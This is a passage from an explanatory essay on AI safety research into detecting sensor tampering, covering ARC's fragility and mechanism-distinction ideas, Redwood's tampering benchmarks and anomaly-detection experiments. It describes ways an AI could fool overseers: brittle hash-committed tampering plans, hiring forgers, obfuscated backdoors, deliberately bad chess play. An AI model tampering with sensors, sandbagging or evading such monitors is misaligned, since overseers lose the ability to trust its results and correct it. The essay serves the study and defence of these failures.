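The overseer doesn't compare the plan with the clean set, so a new kind of defence needn't cause a false positive. In Matolcsi's example, the AI's swarm of nanobots battles a robber's swarm. If the overseer removes half of the AI's swarm, the robber's nanobots may escape with the diamond, and both cameras will then show an empty vault. The unfamiliar physics doesn't affect this test, and neither would a new type of drill.

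This would deal with false positives, one of the main worries about anomaly detection. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher lists these among the objections that concern them most. ARC has also written that if the difference between mechanisms isn't enough to rule out tampering, it will have to find additional structure in the problem. One candidate is the disagreement between sensors when tampering is only half finished.

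### Evidence from failed tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, make a similar argument and credit ARC with much of the thinking behind it. If an AI hacks one of two cameras, the footage will be blatantly inconsistent. If it hacks both badly, the footage may look fake. Either way, people can see that something is wrong. When an AI carries out an honest plan badly, the measurements are more likely to show consistently that the plan failed.

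Roger and colleagues conclude that the measurements must contain more than one bit (a single yes or no). Suppose the vault has one sensor, which reports only "diamond" or "no diamond". If tampering fails, the sensor reports "no diamond", just as it does when an honest defence fails. With *k* such sensors, the readings have 2ᵏ possible combinations, and the sensors agree in only two. Three sensors can disagree in six ways, and ten can disagree in 1,022. A single video camera may also be enough, because a video contains many bits that must be consistent with each other.

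Extra sensors can make half-finished tampering much easier to spot. Suppose a plan tampers with ten cameras, using one action for each, and the overseer tosses a coin for each action to decide whether to keep it. The cameras will agree only if the overseer keeps all ten or removes all ten, and the chance of that is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 512. By contrast, extra sensors didn't help when an explanation included a separate fault for each sensor.

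Roger and colleagues are cautious about how widely this applies. Some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. The overseer can also inspect only the predictor, not the real world, and the predictor may not represent failed tampering in a useful way. Honest failures can produce inconsistent measurements too. If the measurements are tests of a computer program, an ordinary mistake may make the program fail some tests and pass others.

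Training an AI to get good readings also gives it little reward for half-finished tampering, so there may be few examples to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could make some themselves, since fooling one sensor is easier than fooling all of them. Their detector, which looks for evidence of tampering, beat simple baselines on most of their datasets.

### Plans that nobody can read

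Matolcsi thinks the fragility test is clever and might be useful in some cases, but he points out that nobody knows how to carry it out. If the plan were in English, the overseer could delete half the sentences. But he assumes it is in an internal language people can't read, so it isn't obvious where one action ends and the next begins. He expects that fairly crude deletions could still reveal contradictions, as could adding noise to the AI's internal activity. He considers such experiments, sometimes called "getting the AI drunk", very promising.

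None of this requires heuristic arguments, and Matolcsi doesn't see how it fits with the rest of ARC's agenda. The hope seems to be that a good explanation would give the overseer a more principled way to divide up a plan, or to remove some of the reasons it works. As far as he knows, nobody explored how to do this. He had the impression that ARC added the idea after realising that its original test fails in unfamiliar situations, but he asks anyone who knows the history to correct him.

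In *returning to arc*, Christiano says he still believes explanations will help researchers define training objectives in terms of what causes a regularity, but he hasn't spent much time on this recently. The objection matters less to an overseer than to ARC, because an overseer who can catch tampering with crude deletions doesn't need a theory of explanation.

The overseer needs the predictor to be reliable about plans with pieces missing. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a similar problem with asking what a camera that doesn't exist would show. In training, every description of a camera came with readings from a real one. If the predictor's model of the world contains no such camera, the description may lead it to predict as if something unusual were happening, and its prediction may then be useless. Half of a plan might have the same effect if the predictor was trained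 only on complete ones.

### A trillion subsets

A plan with *n* actions has 2ⁿ subsets, so one with 40 actions has about 1.1 trillion. Matolcsi raises the number of subsets as an objection but isn't very worried, because he expects some efficient search to work.

A simple search can be enough to expose tampering. Suppose the AI needs 20 actions to tamper with one camera and another 20 to tamper with a second, and tampering with either camera fails if any of its 20 actions is left out. Deciding by coin toss whether to keep each action would hardly ever expose the plan, because the chance of keeping all 20 actions for a particular camera is about one in a million. But if the overseer removes one action, one camera will show an empty vault while the other still shows a diamond. Testing the removal of each action in turn takes only 40 predictions.

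If the AI has two separate ways to fool each camera, one as a backup, the overseer has to remove at least two actions to make the cameras disagree. A 40-action plan has only 780 pairs of actions, so testing them all is still manageable, but the number of combinations rises quickly as the AI adds more backups.

An AI could also arrange its plan so that any small change stops the tampering completely. In an extreme example from ARC, the AI commits to a hash of its next 50,000 actions, a short code that almost certainly changes if any of the actions do. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the code. If the overseer removes one of the camera actions, the device stops the AI before it can tamper with anything, and the plan looks honest on this check because both cameras show an empty vault.

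ARC used this example against an earlier, looser proposal to recognise hidden tampering by its similarity to visible tampering. An overseer who can remove any subset of the plan can get around it by removing the device as well as the camera action. ARC's more realistic version is harder to deal with. In a chaotic environment, changing the action at step 17 might affect which actions are possible at step 140, so a plan could depend on every step without having a device to remove. If the overseer rejects every plan whose tampering is exposed by removing parts, the tampering plans that remain may be brittle ones like this.

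### Hiring a forger

The AI might also hire a forger to alter both cameras. If hiring the forger is the plan's only action, the overseer can only keep or remove it. Both cameras show a diamond with the forger and an empty vault without one. The cameras agree in both cases, so the plan passes. Matolcsi points out that building a second AI to do the tampering would have the same effect.

To handle delegation in general, ARC suggests that the overseer watch closely for signs that the AI is delegating, and ask friendly AI systems to delegate in the same way to defend the sensors, although training such systems raises its own problems. ARC also thinks it would be a mistake to give up on an approach too early because of counterexamples that involve outside agents. The forger still has to tamper deliberately, so a method that catches an AI tampering directly might also work on the agents it hires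 or builds.

The fragility test would remove parts of what the forger does. For example, the overseer could keep the forger's visit to camera 1 and remove the visit to camera 2, and the cameras would disagree. But this works only if the predictor represents the two visits separately, which it may not do when the forgers are hired people. Watching for delegation avoids this problem but is less precise, since the owner may want the AI to hire guards.

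### When the robber tampers too

Matolcsi also considers a robber who tries to steal the diamond and alter the cameras. Suppose an honest AI guards the diamond and protects each of the two cameras. If the overseer removes the guard and the protection for camera 2, the robber takes the diamond and makes camera 2 show a diamond, while camera 1 shows an empty vault. The cameras disagree, so the overseer rejects an honest plan.

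The test also accepts a bad plan in this situation. If the AI does nothing, the robber takes the diamond and alters both cameras so that both show the diamond as safe. A plan with no actions has no parts to remove, so it passes. The overseer could also remove some of the robber's actions, if the predictor represents them. That would expose the theft, but the honest defence would still fail the test.

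Roger and colleagues describe the same limitation. Evidence of attempted tampering doesn't show whether the AI protected the sensors or someone succeeded in altering them. If researchers could tell these apart, they might be able to train AI systems to protect the sensors. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet. He considers it somewhat serious, but less worrying than not knowing how to implement the test at all.

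The best available reply is that outside tampering may be uncommon. Roger and colleagues think it isn't relevant in most scenarios where people would train an AI not to tamper. This reply doesn't help much with a vault, where the owner expects robbers.

The same false positive can occur without an enemy. Suppose a pressure plate under the diamond has jammed at zero, and the AI's plan includes repairing it. Without the repair, the camera shows a diamond but the plate still reads zero, so the overseer rejects the plan. The owner could avoid this by having people repair the sensors before the AI makes its plan, much as Xu would leave camera improvements to people.

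### Removing gravity from the explanation

As Matolcsi understands it, ARC hopes to handle the forger by removing parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The plan may contain only the decision to hire a forger, but an explanation of the readings would include "the forger will alter camera 1" and "the forger will alter camera 2". Removing either statement gives a contradictory picture.

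Matolcsi says he never understood how this is supposed to work. An explanation of an honest defence also relies on facts such as "gravity is constant", and he writes that he has "no idea" whether the picture would become incoherent if the overseer removed that fact. He allows that the proposal may have a sensible version that he never managed to understand.

The estimated chance that the cameras disagree depends on what the estimator assumes in place of the missing fact. Without gravity, it may not be able to predict whether the diamond stays on its stand. If it still accounts for both cameras filming the same stand, it will predict that they agree, whatever they show. But if it gives each camera an independent 50% chance of showing a diamond, the chance that they disagree is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, and the overseer may reject an honest plan.

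The explanation of an honest defence also includes "light from the diamond reaches camera 2", and removing this fact would cause trouble more directly. Camera 1 should still show a diamond, but the estimator would have no basis for predicting one on camera 2. Every honest plan depends on a fact like this, so an overseer who could remove any part of the explanation would reject them all.

The overseer therefore needs a rule that forbids removing light and gravity but allows removing the forger's visits. The rule could keep every fact that the cameras relied on throughout the clean set. But this brings back the comparison with the clean set, at least for the cameras, and a new camera or new lighting could again cause a false positive.

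## Whether genuine and tampered readings can always be told apart

Every check so far assumes that tampering makes a difference somewhere in the predictor's computation and that the overseer can find that difference in a reasonable time. Even an overseer who deletes mechanisms from an explanation still needs to know which mechanisms a new reading uses. There may be no practical way to tell which of two mechanisms produced a particular reading, even if the mechanisms are quite different.

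Genuine and tampered readings are sometimes easy to tell apart. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes a small circuit that takes three positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and accepts them if max(a, b) = max(b, c). It accepts (3, 7, 5) because *b* is the largest, and (9, 2, 9) because *a* and *c* are equal. About a third of inputs have *b* as the largest, while *a* and *c* are hardly ever equal. Anyone can tell why the circuit accepted an input by looking at the three numbers.

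In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), Christiano says that "plan A" is for there always to be an efficient way to tell apart any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms. He then describes the hardest case he knows, which comes from number theory.

### Numbers that look prime

The Fermat primality test is a quick way to check whether a number *n* is prime:

1. Pick a random whole number *a* smaller than *n*.
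2. Work out the remainder when aⁿ is divided by *n*. Repeated squaring makes this fast even if *n* is enormous.
3. Pass *n* if the remainder is *a*.

Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for most values of *a*, so trying a second or third value usually exposes them. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. There are 646 Carmichael numbers and about 50.8 million primes below a billion, or about one Carmichael number for every 79,000 primes.

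A single explanation covers both. A number *n* passes for every *a* if it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime *p* that divides *n*. Christiano mentions only the condition on p − 1, but the first is also needed. For example, 4 meets his condition because 1 divides 3, but fails the test when *a* is 2.

If *n* is prime, the only *p* to check is *n* itself, and n − 1 obviously divides n − 1. For 561, the values of p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560:

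560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35

The factor 11 shows why this makes 561 pass. If 11 does not divide *a*, then a¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, by a theorem of Fermat's. Since 560 is a multiple of 10, a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves 1, so a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If 11 does divide *a*, both leave 0. Either way, 11 divides a⁵⁶¹ − a. The same argument works for 3 and 17, so 561 divides a⁵⁶¹ − a.

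In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a diamond appearing on camera. Primes correspond to real diamonds, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. Suppose someone asks an AI for a prime above 2 that is the sum of two positive cubes. There isn't one, because

x³ + y³ = (x + y)(x² − xy + y²)

Suppose an AI is searching for a prime above 2 that is the sum of two positive cubes. If it counts a number as prime whenever the number passes the Fermat test for every *a*, it will eventually offer 1,729, which is 1³ + 12³ and also 7 × 13 × 19. Carmichael numbers, the composites that pass this test, are rare among the numbers that pass, but requiring a sum of two positive cubes rules out every real prime above 2. A search for a plan that uses few resources and looks good on camera can select tampering in the same way.

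Deleting part of the explanation doesn't solve this. The overseer could narrow it to "*n* is prime", which covers nearly all the numbers that pass and leaves out 1,729. But to apply this explanation to a new number, they have to know whether the number is prime, and they were relying on the Fermat test to find out.

### How 67 exposes 561

Better tests exist, such as the Miller–Rabin test, which uses a fact about square roots. If *n* is prime and b² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, then *n* divides (b − 1)(b + 1), so it must divide one of the factors. The remainder of *b* is therefore either 1 or n − 1. The test starts with aⁿ⁻¹ and repeatedly halves the exponent, and checks for a square root of 1 that breaks this rule.

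With *n* = 561 and *a* = 2, the remainders are:

| Power | Remainder after division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

Since 2²⁸⁰ is the square of 2¹⁴⁰, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 is composite. We can also use 67 to find factors of 561, because 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, and 66 shares the factor 33 with 561 while 68 shares the factor 17. Only 10 of the 560 possible values of *a* fail to show that 561 is composite.

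Another test, AKS, uses polynomials. If *n* is prime, *n* divides every coefficient of (1 + X)ⁿ except the first and last. In (1 + X)⁵⁶¹, the coefficient of X³ leaves a remainder of 187 instead of 0 when divided by 561. The full expansion is too long to write out when *n* is large, so the test shortens it by setting Xʳ equal to 1 for some small *r*.

### Having one test but not the other

Primes and Carmichael numbers are therefore not an example of mechanisms that nobody can tell apart. Christiano had no such example. He was looking for a function that can give the same output through two clearly distinct mechanisms, with no known efficient way to tell which one produced it.

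The analogy does show that a computation's result can depend on hidden structure without revealing it. The Fermat test's result depends on a number's factors, but the test doesn't reveal them. Christiano gives another example, about pairing things up. Suppose each of ten workers can do some of ten jobs. We can make a grid with a random number wherever a worker can do a job and a zero everywhere else, then calculate its determinant. If the determinant isn't zero, every worker can have a different job, but the calculation doesn't show who should do what. So we can't safely assume that everything affecting a network's output is visible somewhere inside it.

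The analogy also shows that someone can have one test and no obvious way to get a better one. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they found the stronger tests, which Christiano dates to the 1970s. Miller–Rabin and AKS resemble the Fermat test, but no one knows an automatic way to turn it into either of them. They are also more complicated, so a training process that finds the Fermat test might not find them.

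Christiano would like to find a short piece of advice that upgrades the test, perhaps by specifying which parts of it to randomize. If the advice took fewer parameters to write down than the test, training that could find the test could plausibly find the advice too. He thinks this might be possible for AKS. But a fully automatic method would have to discover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers, which he says would be very difficult.

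One reader of the post objected that this is a problem of ability, not alignment, because an AI can hardly use a tampering method it doesn't know about. Christiano replied that the AI only has to predict good readings. It can try actions until the predicted readings look good, just as it can try numbers until one passes the Fermat test. He isn't worried about forms of tampering whose effects the AI can't predict, because the search wouldn't favor them.

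I find his reply convincing as a description of how things could go wrong, but much less so as a forecast.

Whether a number is prime is close to a bare fact, while a diamond has a position, a weight and a history, and affects many sensors in different ways. Christiano himself says that if a predictor were connected to the objects being filmed only as the Fermat test is connected to primes, the connection would be "extremely tenuous".

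### One chance in five

Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that a useful version of the principle behind plan A is true. One argument for the principle is that it would be odd for a circuit's behaviour to depend on structure that nobody can detect. Christiano also knew of no counterexample.

But the principle makes a claim about every possible circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and the physics of complicated systems as well as neural networks. Few claims that broad turn out to be true. The lack of a counterexample is also weak evidence, because it is hard to recognise one without a definition of "distinct". And even if a way to tell two mechanisms apart always exists, training might not find it.

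The other 80% is the chance that the general principle is false. It could fail for some exotic circuit and still hold for cameras and diamonds. Another reader made this argument, expecting the general principle to be false but hoping that sensor tampering has special features that make it easier to detect. Christiano said his own picture was similar, but he still considered 20% high enough to make the general principle a priority until somebody ruled it out.

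### Exceptions that an attacker has hidden

The closest theorems came two years later, from Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. A backdoor is a change that makes a function behave differently on a special input, called the trigger, and almost nowhere else. They study it as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a function *f* and a distribution of inputs.
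2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes an altered function that disagrees with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. A defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description. With unlimited computing time, they can relearn the function from about 1/(5ε) examples, predict its output on the input they received, and repeat this many times. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual output, they flag the input. This works because such a small sample will usually miss the places where the attacker changed the function.

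The chance of a mistake is provably below roughly 15 × *d* × ε, where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. If *d* is 100 and ε is one in a million, this bound is 0.15%.

Even when computing time is limited, a class of functions has an efficient defence if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence for general circuits of reasonable size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. An attacker can scramble the circuit to hide its special treatment of one input.

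A built-in exception and a general rule seem like clearly different mechanisms. So the claim that an overseer can always tell mechanisms apart by examining the finished circuit is, taken literally, false if the cryptographic assumptions hold. Christiano anticipated this in 2022, when he told a reader that no method could work on every circuit because some are obfuscated. He thought this was acceptable because the information needed to unscramble a circuit is no harder to find than the scrambled circuit itself, so training that can find the circuit can also find that information.

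The Alignment Research Center (ARC) builds on a similar idea in its current plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview, ARC researcher Mike Winer accepts that analysing a finished network could be hopeless if someone had obfuscated its weights. ARC therefore wants to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it appears.

This is a better answer to obfuscation than to the problem with primes. An obfuscated circuit hides a difference that was visible when someone built it. Nothing is hidden in the Fermat test, but a person can read its three steps and still not know how to tell 561 from a prime. A complete record of how a network learned those steps needn't contain the Miller–Rabin test either.

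### What else would stop working

If no efficient test for tampering exists, other ways of learning what a model knows face the same problem. Rewarding a reporter for answering questions honestly doesn't help if training can't produce a reporter able to do so. Interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, is limited too, because people could understand every step of a predictor's computation and still have no practical way to tell whether a given plan tampers with the sensors.

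ARC extends the argument to debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. If the best plans come from a predictor whose good and bad predictions not even the debaters can tell apart, the debaters might have to do without it. This would avoid the tampering, but the resulting system might be too weak to compete with less careful ones.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it reports what the agent considers most probable. An AI that knows only the Fermat test could honestly but falsely say that 561 is prime. They prove that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent that is in a position to work out the answer will be truthful whenever it is honest. An agent would not be in that position if the mechanisms behind genuine and tampered readings were indistinguishable.

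### Managing without a test

One of the three fallbacks Christiano suggests is to make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the job properly is easier. People could install many overlapping sensors, try to defeat them, and use other AI systems to look for weaknesses. They could reject a plan whenever the recorded actions left room for reasonable suspicion, without having to prove that tampering had occurred.

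A reader proposed putting a tag with a cryptographic secret inside the diamond. A laser would repeatedly query the tag for proof that it held the secret, so a thief would have to extract the secret or redirect the signal between two frames of video. Christiano thought this could help a lot against someone intercepting the camera's signal. He saw the tag as the weak point, because its sensors would still have to detect an attack in time to destroy the secret.

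Hardening the sensors also doesn't settle what counts as a reading. If a reading is whatever ends up stored in a data centre, an AI that seizes the data centre can set the reading to anything. Christiano is uneasy, too, about a world in which the most capable AI systems would tamper if they could, and only the defenders' greater physical power stops them.

A less demanding fallback is to harden the sensors just enough that nobody can fool them by accident. Tampering would then require some part of the AI to aim for it, and that part might be able to recognise what it was doing even if the predictor couldn't. Carmichael numbers give some support to this hope. Someone picking random numbers that pass the Fermat test will hardly ever choose one, but someone who wants to make one can multiply 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 whenever all three are prime, which gives 1,729 when *k* is 1. Anyone using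 this recipe knows the result isn't prime. However, a search can also find 1,729 through the condition about cubes, without using the recipe. Christiano regards this as the main obstacle, since a system that proposes successful plans might not know why they succeed.

The remaining fallback is to check that the AI knows what is going on. Researchers would define knowledge, design a method that catches any tampering the AI knows about, and verify that the AI understands its situation well enough for the method to apply. They might check that it has a detailed mechanical picture of the vault, or monitor how hard it is to train it to answer questions about the diamond. Christiano describes this as more of a vague catch-all than the other two. He also warns against saying that an AI isn't misaligned if it tampers unknowingly, because "knowledge" is still so poorly defined that this claim could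 excuse almost any failure.

### What makes two mechanisms different

The principle can't be proved or refuted until someone defines what counts as a distinct mechanism. This is difficult even for Neyman's small circuit, which accepts (4, 7, 4) both because *b* is the largest and because *a* and *c* are equal. If the explanation is a proof that the circuit accepts whenever *b* is the largest, it covers this input, and the overseer has no reason to flag it. Someone who thinks the equality matters could reasonably disagree.

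Primes and Carmichael numbers raise the same question, because they look like two mechanisms when we describe the numbers themselves but like a single mechanism when we describe the condition on p − 1. Christiano considered the possibility that tampering and protection are distinct in the relevant sense but primes and Carmichael numbers are not. The principle's hardest case would then no longer count against it, but he worried about redrawing the categories just to avoid an awkward example.

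The Alignment Research Center has made more progress on the related question of whether explanations exist at all. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* considers reversible circuits that turn one string of 3*n* bits into another. A circuit has the property of interest if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. This would be an enormous coincidence in a random circuit. If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit around 1,000 of them should produce outputs that do too. The paper conjectures, roughly, that whenever a circuit has this property, there is a reason for it that a fast algorithm can check.

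Mathematicians can work with a statement that precise. For example, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. Nobody has an equally precise statement about telling mechanisms apart.

### A slow model that defines the right answer

ARC often avoids the problem of how to define an anomaly by assuming that a trusted but very slow model is available. Developers train a faster model to give the same answers, but worry that it may behave well in training and act against them later. An anomaly is then any case in which the two models' answers would differ. The overseer has to catch these cases in about the time the fast model takes, so they can't run the slow model and compare.

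In the vault, the slow model might spend a month tracing the consequences of each plan, while the fast one takes a second. Predicting the slow model's answer is strictly easier than the original problem because nobody has to decide what counts as a different reason. It could also be possible in principle, since the fast model has learned to solve the same problems and may already contain the information needed.

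David Matolcsi doubts that the slow model would help much in finding that information. As he understood the plan, researchers would look for parts of the two models that play equivalent roles. In his chess example, the slow model could be minimax, which works out every possible continuation to the end of the game and takes exponential time. The fast model could be a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activity to parts of minimax's huge calculation. It is then unclear how the overseer would notice the network playing a bad move on purpose.

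He sees a similar difficulty in realistic cases. The slow model might reason at length in words, search the internet or consult people, while the fast one answers in a single pass through its network. Explaining why the two models agree would mean explaining what is on the internet and how people respond to questions.

In the comments on *returning to arc*, Christiano describes another way to handle chess, which doesn't involve matching a slow model. Given a good explanation of the network, an overseer could estimate its chance of winning from a particular position. If the network had decided to play badly, the estimate would fall, because the explanation would have to include whatever makes trying hard lead to more wins. The overseer would see the lower estimate but no statement that the network wasn't trying.

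This avoids Matolcsi's objection about matching parts if ARC can find such an explanation. But it works because the rules of chess define a win. Christiano suggests that an overseer could similarly ask how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. If the AI has tampered so well that an investigation would find nothing, the estimate stays low. The overseer then has to ask about the cause of the readings instead of the readings themselves, which again requires defining a real diamond.

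### ARC's position in 2026

In 2022, ARC was fairly optimistic about this part of the plan. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano wrote that he had some intuition about why it should be possible to check whether a behaviour occurs "because of" a particular explanation, and that he expected significant progress within six months.

Winer is much less hopeful in his 2026 overview, which describes mechanistic anomaly detection as mostly set aside. He can't begin to say how it would work, and doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic that it is possible, and he thinks that if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

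Christiano's return hasn't made this question a higher priority for ARC. In *returning to arc*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically, to extend the methods to models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to predict behaviour that sampling can't reveal. ARC could achieve all three without a general way to tell a real diamond from a tampered reading.

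He still hopes to define a real diamond by what causes the readings, but calls his ideas about this "far from a complete story". ARC is starting with computations whose outcomes it can define exactly. It plans to move on to observable events in the real world, and then to hidden facts about things like the diamond.

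## What detectors have achieved in experiments

Several detectors already run on trained networks, but none computes the kind of explanation ARC wants. They use a statistic as a substitute for checking whether the network produces its output on a new input for the same reason as on trusted data. Some measure how far the network's internal activity on the new input is from its activity on trusted data. Others measure whether changing the network's weights has similar effects on its response to the new input and to trusted data. These statistics can show that a network treats two inputs differently, but not whether the difference matters.

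### Three measurements and a hidden truth

Roger and colleagues built four text datasets in 2023 to test whether tampering can be detected without labelled examples of it. Each example describes a situation and includes several yes-or-no measurements. It also has a true outcome, which the researchers hide from the detector and use only for scoring. In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted part is harder and includes cases where every measurement is positive although the outcome did not happen.

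The vault dataset consists of short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond, and a protector and a robber each run code that can change the list. The program then reports the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and whether "Diamond" appears in the printed contents. In one tampered example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector has already rewritten the code that reports shine and prints the contents, so all three measurements look right.

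| Dataset | Measurements | Hidden outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | Shine, hardness, printed contents | The diamond is still there | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | What an auditor learns from a bank's website, a phone call and its transactions | An AI really made its target profit | Three methods beat the baselines |
| Text | Whether a rewritten text has happy emotions, predictions and a film reference | The original text met the condition for adding them | Two methods beat the baselines |
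| Programs | Results of test cases | The program is correct | Nothing clearly beat the baselines |

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector. For the simple baselines, they trained it further on the trusted examples alone, or on all the examples. For most of the other methods, they trained a probe on the model's internal activity. They trained one probe to separate trusted examples from those whose measurements disagreed, since disagreement usually meant that tampering had partly succeeded. They trained another to separate trusted good readings from untrusted ones, in the hope that tampered readings would look stranger than genuine ones. In a third method, they erased the direction in the model's activity that showed whether all the measurements were positive, then trained a probe on what was left.

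The researchers scored each method by AUROC, which here is the chance that the method ranks a genuine reading above a tampered one. On the vault dataset, the probe trained on disagreements scored 0.93 and the probe for strangeness scored 0.91. Both did about as well on programs with kinds of action that the researchers had left out of training. This is mildly encouraging for an overseer worried about new kinds of action, although the new actions came from the same collection of 105 handwritten templates as the old ones.

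Roger and colleagues also tried to set a threshold without using the hidden outcomes. They fitted two bell curves to the scores, one for tampered readings and one for genuine ones, and aimed to let through 5% of the tampered readings. The two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. But the method needs enough tampered readings to form a separate hump, and the researchers expect real data to be messier.

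Results were worse elsewhere. On the stories, a probe trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, meaning it usually ranked the tampered story above the genuine one. On the programs, the language model was poor even at predicting which tests would pass.

### Exclusion finetuning

Another of Redwood's methods, exclusion finetuning, comes closest to the shared-cause idea. A model may infer whether the diamond is there and separately detect signs that someone has altered each sensor. It can use either to predict that all three measurements will be positive. The researchers want that prediction to depend only on the diamond.

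The model is therefore trained to predict each individual measurement on every example, but its training on the combined prediction leaves out the untrusted examples where all three measurements are positive. Those are the only examples from which the model could learn that three alterations together also produce a good reading. If the training works as intended, the model keeps the connection from the diamond to the combined prediction and never forms one from the alterations.

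Exclusion finetuning is supposed to work because the model keeps learning about individual measurements from the excluded examples. That probably doesn't explain its score of 0.89 on the vault dataset, because the score was 0.90 when Roger and colleagues dropped that part of the training. They also point out that the method should fail if the model makes its combined prediction by predicting each measurement and then checking whether all three are positive. In their summary, exclusion finetuning fails on the other three datasets, and the probe trained on disagreements is the best method on most of the four.

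The paper is inconsistent about how much room for improvement was left. It compares the methods with a probe trained on the true outcomes. In one place it reports that four methods came close to that probe on the vault dataset, and in another that none did.

Later in 2023, Redwood's *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* described the problem as one case of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one and hoping that it does better than its labels. Redwood expected detecting tampering to be easier than the general problem. In the original 2023 benchmark datasets, people or GPT-4 wrote the tampering, and nothing in them was trying to get past a detector. An obvious next experiment was to train an AI that had a reason to tamper.

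### Easy questions from Alice, hard ones from Bob

In 2025, Johnston and colleagues tested a larger collection of detectors on "quirky" language models. They trained each model to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. The detectors had to flag the Bob prompts after learning only from Alice prompts.

In an earlier version of the task, every normal prompt said "Alice" and every anomalous one said "Bob", so a detector could succeed by noticing the name. Johnston and colleagues instead used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained questions from the hardest quarter, with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. Every normal test prompt was therefore new in name, difficulty and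 content, much as an honest plan might be new to an overseer.

Some detectors used the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Others estimated how much each attention head, a small component of the model, contributed to the choice between "yes" and "no". The detectors then scored how unusual each prompt was. One common score was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the trusted average while allowing for the directions in which trusted data normally varies. Another, the local outlier factor, checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours.

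The table gives the AUROC for the average detector and the best one on each task. The models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
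| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Detection was good on arithmetic and unreliable on everything else. Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere, implication and science questions, so its low scores there don't show a weakness in the detectors. But the detectors also did badly on the population and sentiment questions, where Llama did learn to answer differently. The science questions also had a large accidental shift, since the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy ones and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones.

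No detector worked across all the models and tasks. On Mistral, the local outlier factor applied to activations scored 0.999 for addition but 0.513 for implication. The same method applied to attention heads scored 0.957 for implication. An overseer who knew in advance which detector suited each task could do well, but the researchers used the correct answers to find out which one did.

Combining detectors may not help much either, since many of them make the same distinctions. The results of the two activation scores described above had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers of the network. The correlation fell to 0.60 when one of the detectors used attention heads instead, but simply combining the two kinds of measurement didn't improve the results.

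It is also unclear what the successful detectors were responding to. On Mistral, they did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would disagree. A good detector should do this if the model reaches the shared answer in two different ways, but the detectors could also have been responding to the type of name. Modular addition makes the second possibility harder to dismiss, because Mistral hardly changed its behaviour for Bob on that task, yet the detectors still separated the prompts well.

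### Nudging the weights

Functional attribution, a 2026 method by Keenan and colleagues, makes many small changes to the network's weights and records how the loss on each input changes. It does not use the network's internal activity. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, weight changes that damage it should raise the loss on both. If a new input depends on a different mechanism, its loss should not rise and fall with the loss on trusted samples.

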